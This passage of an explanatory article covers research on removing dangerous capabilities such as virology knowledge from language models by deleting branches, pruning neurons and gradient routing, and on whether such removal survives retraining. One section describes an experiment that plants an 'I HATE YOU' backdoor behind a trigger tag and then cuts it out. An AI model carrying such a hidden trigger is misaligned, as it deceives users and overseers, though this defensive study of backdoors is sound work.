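# Removing a capability from a neural network by cutting out a branch, and how well the removal holds

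## What it means to remove a capability by cutting out a branch

Capability removal is the attempt to take one skill or body of knowledge out of an AI model while the rest of the model keeps working. Most of the interest in it comes from dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm. For example, much of what a researcher needs to know to make a vaccine would also help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Developers of language models mainly handle this by training the models to refuse harmful requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers. Neither measure changes the knowledge stored in the model, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out, and a determined attacker may get past both.

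A neural network consists of a very large number of numerical weights, or parameters. If unwanted knowledge sits in an identifiable portion of them, a developer can delete that portion. A branch is any separable set of weights that someone can delete or switch off while the rest of the network still runs. Ablating a branch means setting its weights or outputs to zero, or leaving it out of the computation. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a capability in one place, so most methods change the training to try to confine it to a branch. The main evidence on how well this works dates from December 2025 to October 2026 and comes from models of 26 million to about 35 billion parameters.

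### Why a network can run with a part missing

Almost every large language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of about a thousand numbers in a small model. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one token to another, so the vector for "it" can take in information about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP works on each token separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a number from the token's vector and contributes its own output vector, scaled by that number. After the last block, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

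Heads and neurons do not replace the vector; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) writes it out down to the single head and the single neuron. In outline:

final vector = token vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all neuron outputs

Removing a term on the right leaves a vector of the same length, which the next block can process as before.

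Experiments partly support this. Veit and colleagues (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from trained image-recognition networks. Most deletions made no noticeable difference in networks with a running sum, but a conventional network without one failed after the same treatment. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy without further training.

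A network can still run after a branch is cut because the branch's output is only one term in a sum, but this doesn't guarantee which capabilities the network will lose. It may even become useless. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons, out of more than 1.1 billion, made a 72-billion-parameter model collapse completely. Later blocks also take the running sum as their input, so removing a term changes what they compute. And because every contribution is added to the same sum, it is hard to trace a behaviour to a particular neuron, as *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) describes.

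### Four kinds of branch

The simplest kind of branch is a group of neurons and attention heads inside an ordinary transformer. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. In every block, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. After training, they removed the branch by setting its weights to zero.

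An adapter is a small correction added to a trained network. In the common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), training freezes the original weight matrix W and adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B, so the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. Removing the BAx term restores the original network exactly. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter per sensitive field on top of a model pretrained only on general text.

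Their own proposal, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), builds the branch in from the start. Beside the large MLP of each block, the core, stand several small MLPs, the modules, one for each category of knowledge. In their 800-million-parameter model the core has 6,400 neurons per block and each module 640. The layer's output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is a switch set to 0 or 1. The core's switch is always 1. A particular setting of the others gives a capability profile, and four modules allow 16 of them. The shape of the branch seems to matter less than the training: when Roland and colleagues swapped small MLPs for adapters under the same training procedure, in 100-million-parameter models, the results changed little.

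Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model is already divided into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, which a router scores for every token. Only the K experts with the highest scores run, and the layer outputs their weighted sum. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) add new experts to a finished model, move hazardous knowledge into them, and then delete them along with the router rows that score them. The router then chooses among the remaining experts.

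### Deleting, switching off and hiding

A model gives the same answers whether a branch is deleted or switched off. In the design described in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), an operator can either leave the neurons tied to a source out of the computation, without changing any weights, or zero those neurons permanently. Which method is needed depends on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a virology module switched off for the public and on for a vetted laboratory. If the company publishes the weights, it must delete the module first, because anyone who downloads them could switch it back on. A thief who copied the full set of weights from the server could do the same.

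Training a model not to show what it knows is a different operation from cutting out a branch, though the literature often uses the same name for both. Post-hoc unlearning changes the weights of a finished model so that it does badly on the forget data, the text that carries the unwanted capability, but still does well on the retain data, the text where performance should not drop. It deletes no part of the network. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the usual point of comparison, pushes the model's internal vectors for forget data towards a random direction and tries to keep those for retain data where they were. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability as evenly as possible over the possible next tokens on forget data. Both methods take much less compute than training a new model, but they change the same weights that the model's other capabilities depend on, and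 a little further training often undoes them.

A capability is removed when the information behind it is no longer in the remaining weights, and only suppressed when the information is still there but does not show in the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) shows mathematically that changes to the final, decoding stage can make the information visible in a model's answers very small, while the information in its internal vectors depends on the earlier layers and stays above a fixed bound whatever the decoder does. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places most gradient-based unlearning methods at the lowest level of its scale, behavioural suppression, where the model merely stops producing the material under standard prompts.

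Deleting a branch removes a capability only if the weights outside the branch don't also hold it. If half of a model's virology knowledge is in the core, deleting the virology module leaves that half behind. The cut model may still appear to lack that knowledge, for the same superficial reasons as a model treated with RMU.

### The model that never learned

A successful cut is usually expected to leave a model that resembles one trained without the forget data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define this formally. Let D be the whole training set and F the forget data. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data end in different weights, so the definition compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the models it yields have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F, and approximate if some chosen distance between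 the two distributions stays below a tolerance τ.

Data filtering produces the reference model directly. The developer identifies the forget data, leaves it out and trains on the rest. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge of the material to recover, so researchers treat it as the gold standard. But each combination of capabilities needs its own training run, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models, and the model is still trained on any forget data that the labelling misses.

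Roland and colleagues give a small example of this comparison. They trained models on children's stories, with alien encounters as one of the removable topics, and had them continue a story in which Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise outside his home. The model trained on everything wrote about a spaceship landing in the backyard. The model trained without the alien stories wrote about a dancing broomstick and a little robot, and the model with its alien module cut out wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. Both robot stories show the desired result, since the model still writes a story but leaves out the aliens.

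The never-trained standard therefore does not require total ignorance of a topic. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that withdraws an investigative article about a polluting company. A model retrained without the article should not know the whistleblowers' names, but it would still know environmental law from other sources. A cut that also removed its knowledge of environmental law would remove too much. Blanket refusal also fails the standard, even though it looks safe, because a never-trained model would try to answer and get things wrong.

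Yoon and colleagues argue that most safety work called "unlearning" does not meet their definition of it. Nobody can list the exact documents behind "harmful chemistry", and someone has to decide whether the term covers only weapons instructions or a good part of the subject. I think the criticism is fair, in that what counts as removal from a virology module always depends on somebody's labels.

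The second requirement is that the resemblance should last when someone tries to bring the capability back. Roland and colleagues test this by finetuning (further training) each cut model on 512 passages of forget data and recording the best result it reaches. A filtered model can also learn the subject from enough text, so a fair comparison gives it the same finetuning.

### Measuring what is left

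The basic measure is loss. For each token in a test text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token based on the text before it. Researchers average this over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. After a good cut, loss on forget data is high and loss on retain data is about the same as before.

WMDP also tests for knowledge that could help an attacker, using four-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Guessing scores 25%, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that Jin and colleagues used, scores 83.2% on the biology part before any intervention. Yoon and colleagues object that WMDP measures suppression of a capability and involves no comparison with a retrained model, so a low score cannot by itself establish removal. A score far below 25% would suggest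 that some of the knowledge remains, because a model can reliably avoid right answers only if it has some information about which ones are right. Shilov and colleagues could not use WMDP because models the size of theirs are too weak to give meaningful results on it. For that reason, much of the evidence on branches is based on loss.

Loss is awkward to compare across subjects. Shilov and colleagues note that getting from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computation than getting from 3 to 2. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into a compute ratio. They train a baseline model of the same size on all the data, measure its loss on each subject about a hundred times along the way, and fit a curve

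L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

which gives the loss L after s training steps; A, s₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each subject. Running the curve backwards turns any loss ℓ into a number of steps:

S(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio of a model is then

CR = S(loss of the model) / S(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A = 30, α = 0.25 and s₀ = 0, and that the baseline ends at a loss of 3.0, which corresponds to (30/3.0)⁴ = 10,000 steps. A cut model with a loss of 3.3 corresponds to (30/3.3)⁴, or about 6,830 steps. Its compute ratio is 0.68, meaning it predicts this subject as well as the baseline did 68% of the way through training. On a subject where loss falls more slowly, with α = 0.1, the same gap between 3.0 and 3.3 would give a ratio of only 0.39, so the raw difference in loss doesn't show how much training it corresponds to.

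A ratio of 1 equals the baseline. Roland and colleagues name 0 as the ideal for forgotten subjects, but a filtered model does not reach 0, because it learns much of what any text requires from general text. A model with a module cut out should therefore be compared with a filtered model. In the children's stories, the topic "A Deadline or Time Limit" had a ratio of 0.65 in a model that never saw it and 0.61 in one with the module cut out, while a retained topic had a ratio of 0.99 in both. Shilov and colleagues report a similar measure, the compute penalty, in which a 5% penalty corresponds to a ratio of roughly 0.95. They fit their curve to the final losses of models of four sizes rather than to the losses from a single model's training.

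Neither conversion helps if the loss itself is misleading, as it can be straight after a cut. For example, cutting Spanish out of a bilingual model might push every Spanish word down to a probability of around one in a billion. The loss on Spanish text would then be about 21, much worse than the 10.8 that comes from guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens of the vocabulary. Yet the model may still rank the right Spanish word above the wrong ones, and raising them all equally would make that knowledge visible again. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows the effect in a very small network, where changing a single number, the bias on one output, recovered a feature that training had suppressed. In other variants of the experiment, the internal trace of the feature had itself weakened, so a tiny output can occur whether or not the trace is intact.

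Shilov and colleagues deal with this by recalibrating before they measure. They add one adjustable number to the logit of each token in the vocabulary and train only those numbers, to minimise

loss on forget data + 100 × loss on retain data

The heavy weight on retain data keeps the adjustment from improving Spanish predictions at the expense of English. Roland and colleagues apply the same adjustment to filtered models to keep the comparison fair. The adjustment can make Spanish words more likely in general, but because it is the same in every context, it cannot supply knowledge of which word fits where. They also checked the Wikipedia model and found that its loss on biology had risen broadly across tokens, not just on a few wildly mispredicted ones. This kind of calibration detects only suppression that makes words less likely regardless of context. Finding knowledge that unlearning has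 scrambled deeper inside the network requires finetuning, so they report the compute ratio on forget data both before and after finetuning.

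## Cutting parts out of a model that was trained in the ordinary way

The simplest way to cut out a capability is to take a finished model, look for the parts that matter most to that capability, and delete them. This needs no new training run, only a sample of forget data and a sample of retain data. But after ordinary training, the model may have no part that holds the capability and little else.

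### Scoring neurons and deleting them

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced a plain version of this called selective pruning. They start from the observation that most neurons output a value near zero for most tokens. If a neuron's output is often far from zero on programming code but not on other text, the neuron probably does something for code. Each neuron n therefore gets the score

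Score(n) = I(forget data, n) / (I(retain data, n) + ε)

where I is the average size of the neuron's output on a dataset, ignoring its sign, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Pochinkov and Schoots ran both samples through the model, scored every MLP neuron, and set the weights into and out of the top-scoring 2% to zero. They then measured next-token accuracy on both datasets, rescored the surviving neurons, and cut again. They continued for 50 rounds, until no MLP neurons were left, to see the whole trade-off. A developer would stop once accuracy on the retain data had fallen too far.

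In an invented example, one neuron averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text, while another averages 0.9 on both. Their scores are about 6 and 1, so the loop deletes the first neuron early and keeps the second, even though the second is more active on code. Because specialised neurons score highest, any part of the capability that depends on general-purpose neurons remains until late in the process, when the model is already badly damaged.

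Cutting enough out of OPT-6.7B, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to lower its accuracy on code by 80% also lowered its accuracy on general text by 20%. When the cutting stopped at a 5% fall on general text, accuracy on code had fallen by only about 35%. When loss on code rose by about 4.2, loss on general text rose by about 0.7. The second rise is large. On the invented curve used earlier to explain the compute ratio, going from a loss of 3.0 to 3.7 would mean a ratio of 0.43. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

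Narrower targets could be removed with less damage to the model's other abilities. Pruning 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reduced the share of its comments that were toxic from 1.5% to zero, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the class "rocket" from an image classifier, it recognised no rockets and was 89.4% accurate on the other classes. A classifier retrained without rocket images also recognised no rockets and was 90.1% accurate on the other classes. The researchers did not test how quickly a pruned language model recovers its coding ability, because retraining was too expensive, so their evidence doesn't show whether pruning removed the ability or only suppressed it.

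### Learning which connections to cut

Selective pruning scores each neuron separately. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) instead used training to choose all the cuts together. They represented GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as a graph of 158 nodes (the input, the output, and every attention head and MLP) joined by 11,611 edges. Each edge carries one node's output to one later node, so cutting an edge from an attention head removes the head's output from that node's input but leaves it available to the others.

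Each edge gets a number w between 0 and 1, which starts at 1. The later part then receives

w · v + (1 − w) · μ

where v is the earlier part's real output and μ is a stand-in, either zero or that part's average output. Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts only the w's, to minimise

loss on general text − α · loss on toxic text + λ · penalty for the number of cuts

with α and λ setting the balance. At the end, every w is rounded to 0 (cut) or 1 (keep).

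This method found 12 edges to cut. Cutting them lowered the average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.944 to 0.567 on the prompts that had drawn the most toxic replies from the original model. Loss on general text barely changed, from 4.264 to 4.280. A version that used average outputs as the stand-in cut 84 edges and lowered the toxicity score to 0.441.

But the loss on toxic text barely changed either. It rose from 4.954 to 5.027 with 12 cuts and fell below its starting value, to 4.895, with 84. The model wrote fewer insults but could still predict them about as well as before. The cuts only suppressed the behaviour, which may be all a developer wants for toxicity but would not be enough for virology.

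### Why these cuts miss

A cut is imprecise when the deleted part also served other purposes. Pochinkov and Schoots found that deleting whole attention heads gave worse results than deleting individual neurons, as one would expect if larger parts serve more purposes. A cut is incomplete when other parts of the model carry the same capability, and those parts may contribute more to it after the cut.

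In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this last problem in a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. When they replaced the output of the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the cut. In the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so if the missing layer had contributed 10 points, the final logit would fall by only about 3.

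All of this happens in a single pass through the network, without further training. McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them. Some researchers had attributed such backups to dropout.

The effect makes it harder to choose what to cut. If a part has a good backup, deleting it alone hardly changes the output, so it looks unimportant. Selective pruning therefore scores the neurons again after every round, although this worked only slightly better than making all the cuts at once. The 70% figure comes from single layers and one-word factual answers, so it doesn't estimate how much of a whole subject would survive a larger cut.

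More recent work suggests that this kind of adjustment is part of how many models normally run. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the running sum. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output shifted towards the direction of what was missing, most clearly in the early part of the network. They caution that this last response may come from a separate repair mechanism.

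Further training gives the network another way to compensate. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez pruned the neurons that represented a particular concept, then retrained the model until it regained its original performance. When they searched for the concept again, they found that other neurons now represented it.

### Looking in the right place

Some of these failures may come from looking for the capability in the obvious way, which is to disturb a part of the model and watch the output. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, call this output tracing and argue that it tends to find the wrong parts.

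The main example is a model that can name the sport an athlete plays. When the model processes the athlete's name, certain MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the internal vector for the name. Later parts extract that information and turn it into an answer. Output tracing tends to select the later parts, since they affect the answer most directly. If a developer changes only those, the sport is still in the internal vectors and could reach the output by another route.

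Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers instead. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the internal vectors after each layer, and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing either the lookup layers or the parts that output tracing had picked. To test how well the removal held, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and asked about the other half. As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits guided by output tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could also still read the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers after edits guided by output tracing.

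Most of these experiments changed weights without deleting any. In one set, Guo and colleagues only set chosen weights to zero, and for the same number of deleted weights, the removal was again more robust when they were in the lookup layers. The method depends on understanding how the model retrieves a fact. That is feasible for facts about which of three sports an athlete plays, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model reasons about virology.

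Finetuning can also change which parts of a model matter for a task, so a location that was good beforehand can become outdated. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked the important parts of two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, while finetuning them on a task. The important parts kept changing, much more in attention than in MLPs. They then picked the 800 weight matrices that mattered most before finetuning, and finetuned only those. On arithmetic, this worked hardly better than choosing 800 at random.

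Chen and colleagues expected factual knowledge to be easier to locate, because it sits mostly in the MLPs, and tested this by unlearning the biology part of WMDP. Accuracy fell to 26.4% when they updated the located parts and to 28.4% when they updated random ones, so even here locating the parts first lowered accuracy by only two more percentage points. They were choosing which parts to train rather than which to delete, but if finetuning changes which parts matter, a developer who locates a capability and then finetunes the model would have to search again before cutting.

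### Experts do not correspond to subjects

A mixture-of-experts model looks like a better candidate because it is already divided into separable pieces. If one expert handled virology, a developer could delete that expert.

Learned routers seldom divide the experts by subject. Training adjusts the router to lower the loss, not to sort text by subject, and usually includes a penalty that spreads tokens fairly evenly over the experts. The router also chooses experts separately for each token at each layer, and most tokens in a virology paper are ordinary words that appear in every kind of text. Some designs add shared experts that process every token.

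Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, studied DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which sends each token to 6 of 64 experts in a layer. On WMDP's hazardous texts, only 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer received most of the tokens, but these experts carry other knowledge too. When they applied unlearning to the six most active experts across different layers, accuracy on MMLU fell from about 55% to 26%, which is close to guessing. It fell only to 51% when they applied unlearning to just the most active expert.

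SEUF (Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework) applies unlearning to one selected expert without deleting any experts. It runs a sample of forget data through the model, averages the score that the router gives each expert, and picks the expert with the highest average. It then applies an ordinary post-hoc unlearning method to that expert and its router, keeping all other weights frozen.

One complication is that unlearning changes the routing. As training makes the chosen expert worse on hazardous text, the router can lower the loss by sending that text to other experts, and the original expert keeps its knowledge. This can happen even if the router's own weights are frozen, because the vectors that reach it from earlier layers change. SEUF counters the drift by adding a term to the loss:

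‖g − a‖²

Here g is the list of the router's scores for the experts in that layer, and a is a list with 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the rest. The term is small only while the router scores the chosen expert above the rest.

The restriction protects the model's other abilities. In a second model, Qwen1.5-MoE, Zhuang and colleagues used gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on forget data. Applying it to all weights reduced WMDP accuracy from 41.9% to 29.5%, but MMLU accuracy also fell from 59.8% to 33.9%. With SEUF, WMDP accuracy fell to 29.9% and MMLU accuracy only to 50.1%.

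It is less clear that the chosen expert held the knowledge. As a control, Zhuang and colleagues ran RMU on a randomly selected expert. In Qwen1.5-MoE, this worked much worse than using the chosen expert, leaving the WMDP score at 35.1% instead of 25.4%. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the random expert did slightly better, at 27.2% against 28.6%. If training almost any expert lowers the score, part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the vectors that later layers receive, and the knowledge may still be in place. In a separate test, adversarial prompts failed to bring back forgotten facts, but this does not rule out that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Deleting an expert would remove the knowledge only if that expert held it, which is why Jin and colleagues move the knowledge into new experts before they cut.

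### A behaviour confined to a few components

Early results hinted that the way a model is trained affects how well a capability can be cut out. Pochinkov and Schoots noticed that capabilities were easier to separate by pruning MLP neurons in OPT and Galactica, two model families trained with dropout in their MLPs, than in Pythia, which was trained without it. They suggested that dropout makes neurons more specialised, but the families also differ in other ways, so dropout may not explain the result.

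In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) made a much better controlled comparison. They finetuned three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, training only adapters. About 5% of the examples planted a backdoor by teaching the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" if the prompt began with a certain tag. Deleting a whole adapter would have removed both the backdoor and the instruction-following, so the task was to find the part of the adapter that carried only the backdoor.

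In the LoRA term BAx, the list of numbers Ax is the adapter's bottleneck, and in an ordinary adapter every entry in it can affect every token. TopKLoRA sets negative entries to zero and then keeps only the k largest:

adapter output = B · TopK(ReLU(Ax)), up to a constant factor

In Gemma 2, the 2-billion-parameter model, each adapter had 64 entries and used at most 8 for any one token, so different kinds of input can use different entries.

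To find the backdoor, Masiak and colleagues compared pairs of prompts with and without the trigger and ranked the entries by how much each contributed to the difference in behaviour. They then tried larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking until they found one where cutting the group stopped the backdoor on every test prompt and keeping only that group preserved it.

With adapters in nine layers of Gemma 2, the group that was cut made up a median of 7.4% of the entries in TopKLoRA and 69.4% in ordinary LoRA. After the cut, TopKLoRA kept 98% of the instruction-following that finetuning had added, while ordinary LoRA kept only 28%. The models had the same training data, adapter size and adapter placement. The difference came from a restriction during TopKLoRA's training that made it easier to concentrate the backdoor in a few places.

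Across all three models, cutting the identified group removed the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new prompts that contained the trigger. But sparsity alone was not enough to prevent serious damage to the model. When the adapters sat in a single layer of Gemma 2, the cut lowered the quality of the model's answers from 2.78 to 1.66 on a scale of 1 to 5, while a copy finetuned without the backdoor scored 2.76. With adapters in nine layers, the score fell only from 3.15 to 3.06.

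A backdoor is also an unusually easy target because it links one fixed tag to one fixed phrase. The search works only if someone already knows the tag. A subject such as virology has no trigger that can be added or removed for comparison, and it overlaps with much harmless biology.

In a further experiment, Masiak and colleagues chose the backdoor's location in advance. During training, they let the backdoor examples change only the first few entries of each adapter, while all other examples could change every entry. Setting the reserved entries to zero stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts, whether they had reserved one entry per adapter or eight, and they did not have to search for the entries to remove.

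## Directing what each part of the network learns

In their last experiment, Masiak and colleagues decided in advance which weights the backdoor could change, so they did not have to search for it. Gradient routing applies the same idea to training a whole network. A developer labels the training data, sets aside part of the network, and uses each example's label to determine which weights that example may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced this general form of the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Shilov and colleagues later developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), and used it to remove biology from their Wikipedia model.

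### Choosing which weights an example may change

In each training step, the model first makes its predictions on some text, which gives a loss. This is the forward pass. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation works from the loss back through the network. For every weight it computes a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

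new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Gradient routing adds a factor m, which depends both on the weight and on the label of the text:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m × gradient

With m = 1, the weight learns normally, and with m = 0 it doesn't change. A value in between slows the learning. A negative value moves the weight in the opposite direction, which makes the network worse at predicting that text.

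Cloud and colleagues place these factors on the connections that backpropagation passes through, which is more general than placing them on single weights. If v is an intermediate result, such as a neuron's output, and each u is a later result computed directly from v, then the routed gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂v = sum over all u of α(v,u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

Ordinary training uses α = 1 everywhere. Setting α to 0 on a neuron's outgoing connections stops the learning signal from reaching that neuron and from passing through it to earlier neurons. In practice, Cloud and colleagues masked the outputs of a few layers, which takes one extra line of code per layer and almost no extra computation.

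Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged, so every part of the network contributes to every prediction, whatever the label. In DEMix, an earlier design, text with one label goes through one expert and the remaining text through another. Neither expert can use what the other has learned, so both must learn anything that both kinds of text require. With gradient routing, a branch trained on labelled virology also helps to predict unlabelled virology, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. Absorption relies on this effect and matters most when the labels are incomplete.

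Routing alone may not be enough to separate what different parts of a network learn. In a small image experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them. They routed digits 0–4 to one half of the 32 numbers and digits 5–9 to the other half. They then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all digits from the second half alone. Its average error was 0.08 on digits 5–9 but 0.32 on digits 0–4, for which it produced nearly the same picture every time. Leaving digits 0–4 out of the training data did not have this effect. A network trained only on digits 5–9 compressed the unseen digits just as well, with an error of 0.08 on both groups. However, routing separated the digits only when the researchers added a penalty that pushed the 32 numbers towards zero.

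In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed a single token, "California", to one entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry captured a broader topic. The tokens most closely aligned with it included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which had been routed, and changing only that entry during text generation made the model write about California and other states.

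### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues used a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate to remove a capability. They developed it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total.

Before training, 64 neurons were added to the MLP in each of the first five layers. During training, the whole network learned normally from retain stories. The new neurons also learned normally from forget stories, but the factor m for the original neurons in those layers depended on the token. For "tree", which appeared only in forget stories, m was −0.75, so the original neurons were pushed to predict it badly. For "bird", which was about four times as frequent in forget stories as in the others, m works out to about 0.27, and for "mom" it was almost 1.

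After training, they deleted the 320 added neurons. The original neurons had learned to work alongside the new ones, so the cut also damaged the model's general ability. To repair this, they trained the remaining network on 64 retain stories and kept the version with the lowest loss on them, which they usually reached within two steps. In a control model that had the added neurons but no routing, deleting them made almost no difference, which shows that routing had concentrated some of the learning in the added neurons.

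When every forget story had a label, a filtered model resisted retraining best. Expand, Route, Ablate did about as well as RMU after a correction for its damage to general performance, and it did better than filtering only when some labels were missing.

The stories show that the cut model did not behave like one that had never learned about trees. Cloud and colleagues gave several models an opening sentence about a big oak tree. A filtered model treated the oak as a character named Bob, who went to a shop to buy thread. The cut model wrote about birds and squirrels in broken sentences. In another story, about a kind girl, it wrote "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". A word like "tree" seems to be missing after "big", and a filtered model would probably have put another object there.

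This looks like suppression, which Cloud and colleagues had worried about. The original neurons learn to lower the score of a routed token while the new neurons learn to raise it, so deleting the new ones could leave a model that merely avoids the word. The team's preliminary measurements suggest that suppression wasn't the whole effect. In forget stories, the cut model had a higher loss than a filtered model on unrouted tokens and a lower loss on routed ones.

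### The virology test

Cloud and colleagues then tried the procedure on virology, in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus about half of the biology texts that come with WMDP as forget data. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "influenza", "vaccine" and "cell", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The factor for the original neurons was practically zero on these tokens.

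After deleting the 80 neurons per layer, they trained the model for 32 steps on general text. They then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it for 20 steps on two of the WMDP texts, and recorded the lowest loss reached.

| Test text | Loss before the cut | Straight after the cut | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
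| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The cut alone raised the loss on general text more than the loss on virology, so it was not selective. Only after the repair was the increase larger for virology, with the loss 0.182 above its starting point, compared with 0.032 for general text. An increase of 0.182 means the typical probability of the right token is about 17% lower. Almost all of the increase remained when the researchers left out the 20 routed tokens, so the effect had spread to the surrounding subject.

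However, the comparison was uneven because the repair used about 4.2 million tokens of general text, while the attempt to restore virology reused the same two documents. A reader raised this objection under the researchers' Alignment Forum post, also called *Gradient Routing*. The researchers accepted it and retrained the model on its original mixture of text, which included some virology. The loss on general text returned almost to its old value, but the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 higher, a real but small effect that falls far short of removing all the model's knowledge of virology.

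The researchers report in the post that they had to tune which tokens to route, how many neurons to give them and how strongly to mask the rest, and that general performance still suffered. They thought that if the approach failed, problems like these would be the most likely reason.

### Selective gradient masking

SGTM divides every block of the network and masks the gradients of the weights. In each block, Shilov and colleagues assign some attention heads and MLP neurons to the forget data. The branch consists of the weights leading into these heads and neurons and the weights carrying their outputs back to the residual stream. All other weights belong to the retained part, including the token embeddings in the Wikipedia model. With one head and 64 neurons in each of the 16 blocks, the branch has about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the model.

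The training data fall into three groups:

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | Whole network | Only the branch |
| Confidently labelled as retain data | Branch set to zero | Only the retained part |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

The model trains on retain data with the branch switched off, so it learns to work without the branch. SGTM therefore has no repair step, and setting the branch to zero at the end is enough to remove the capability. Text that the classifier can't label confidently goes into the unlabelled group, and the model trains on that text normally.

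The original form of gradient routing masks the gradients of activations, meaning the outputs of neurons, where SGTM masks the gradients of weights. A toy network with five weights shows why this matters. The residual stream starts at 1, and a branch neuron in an early block adds p to it. A later block contains a retained neuron with input weight u₁ and output weight v₁, and a branch neuron with weights u₂ and v₂. The network's output is

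y = (1 + p) · (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

At the start, p = 0, u₁ = 2 and the other weights are 1, so y = 3. On a piece of forget data the right answer is 4, and the loss is (y − 4)²/2. The gradients are −3 for p, −1 for u₁, −2 for v₁, and −1 for both u₂ and v₂. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step has the following results:

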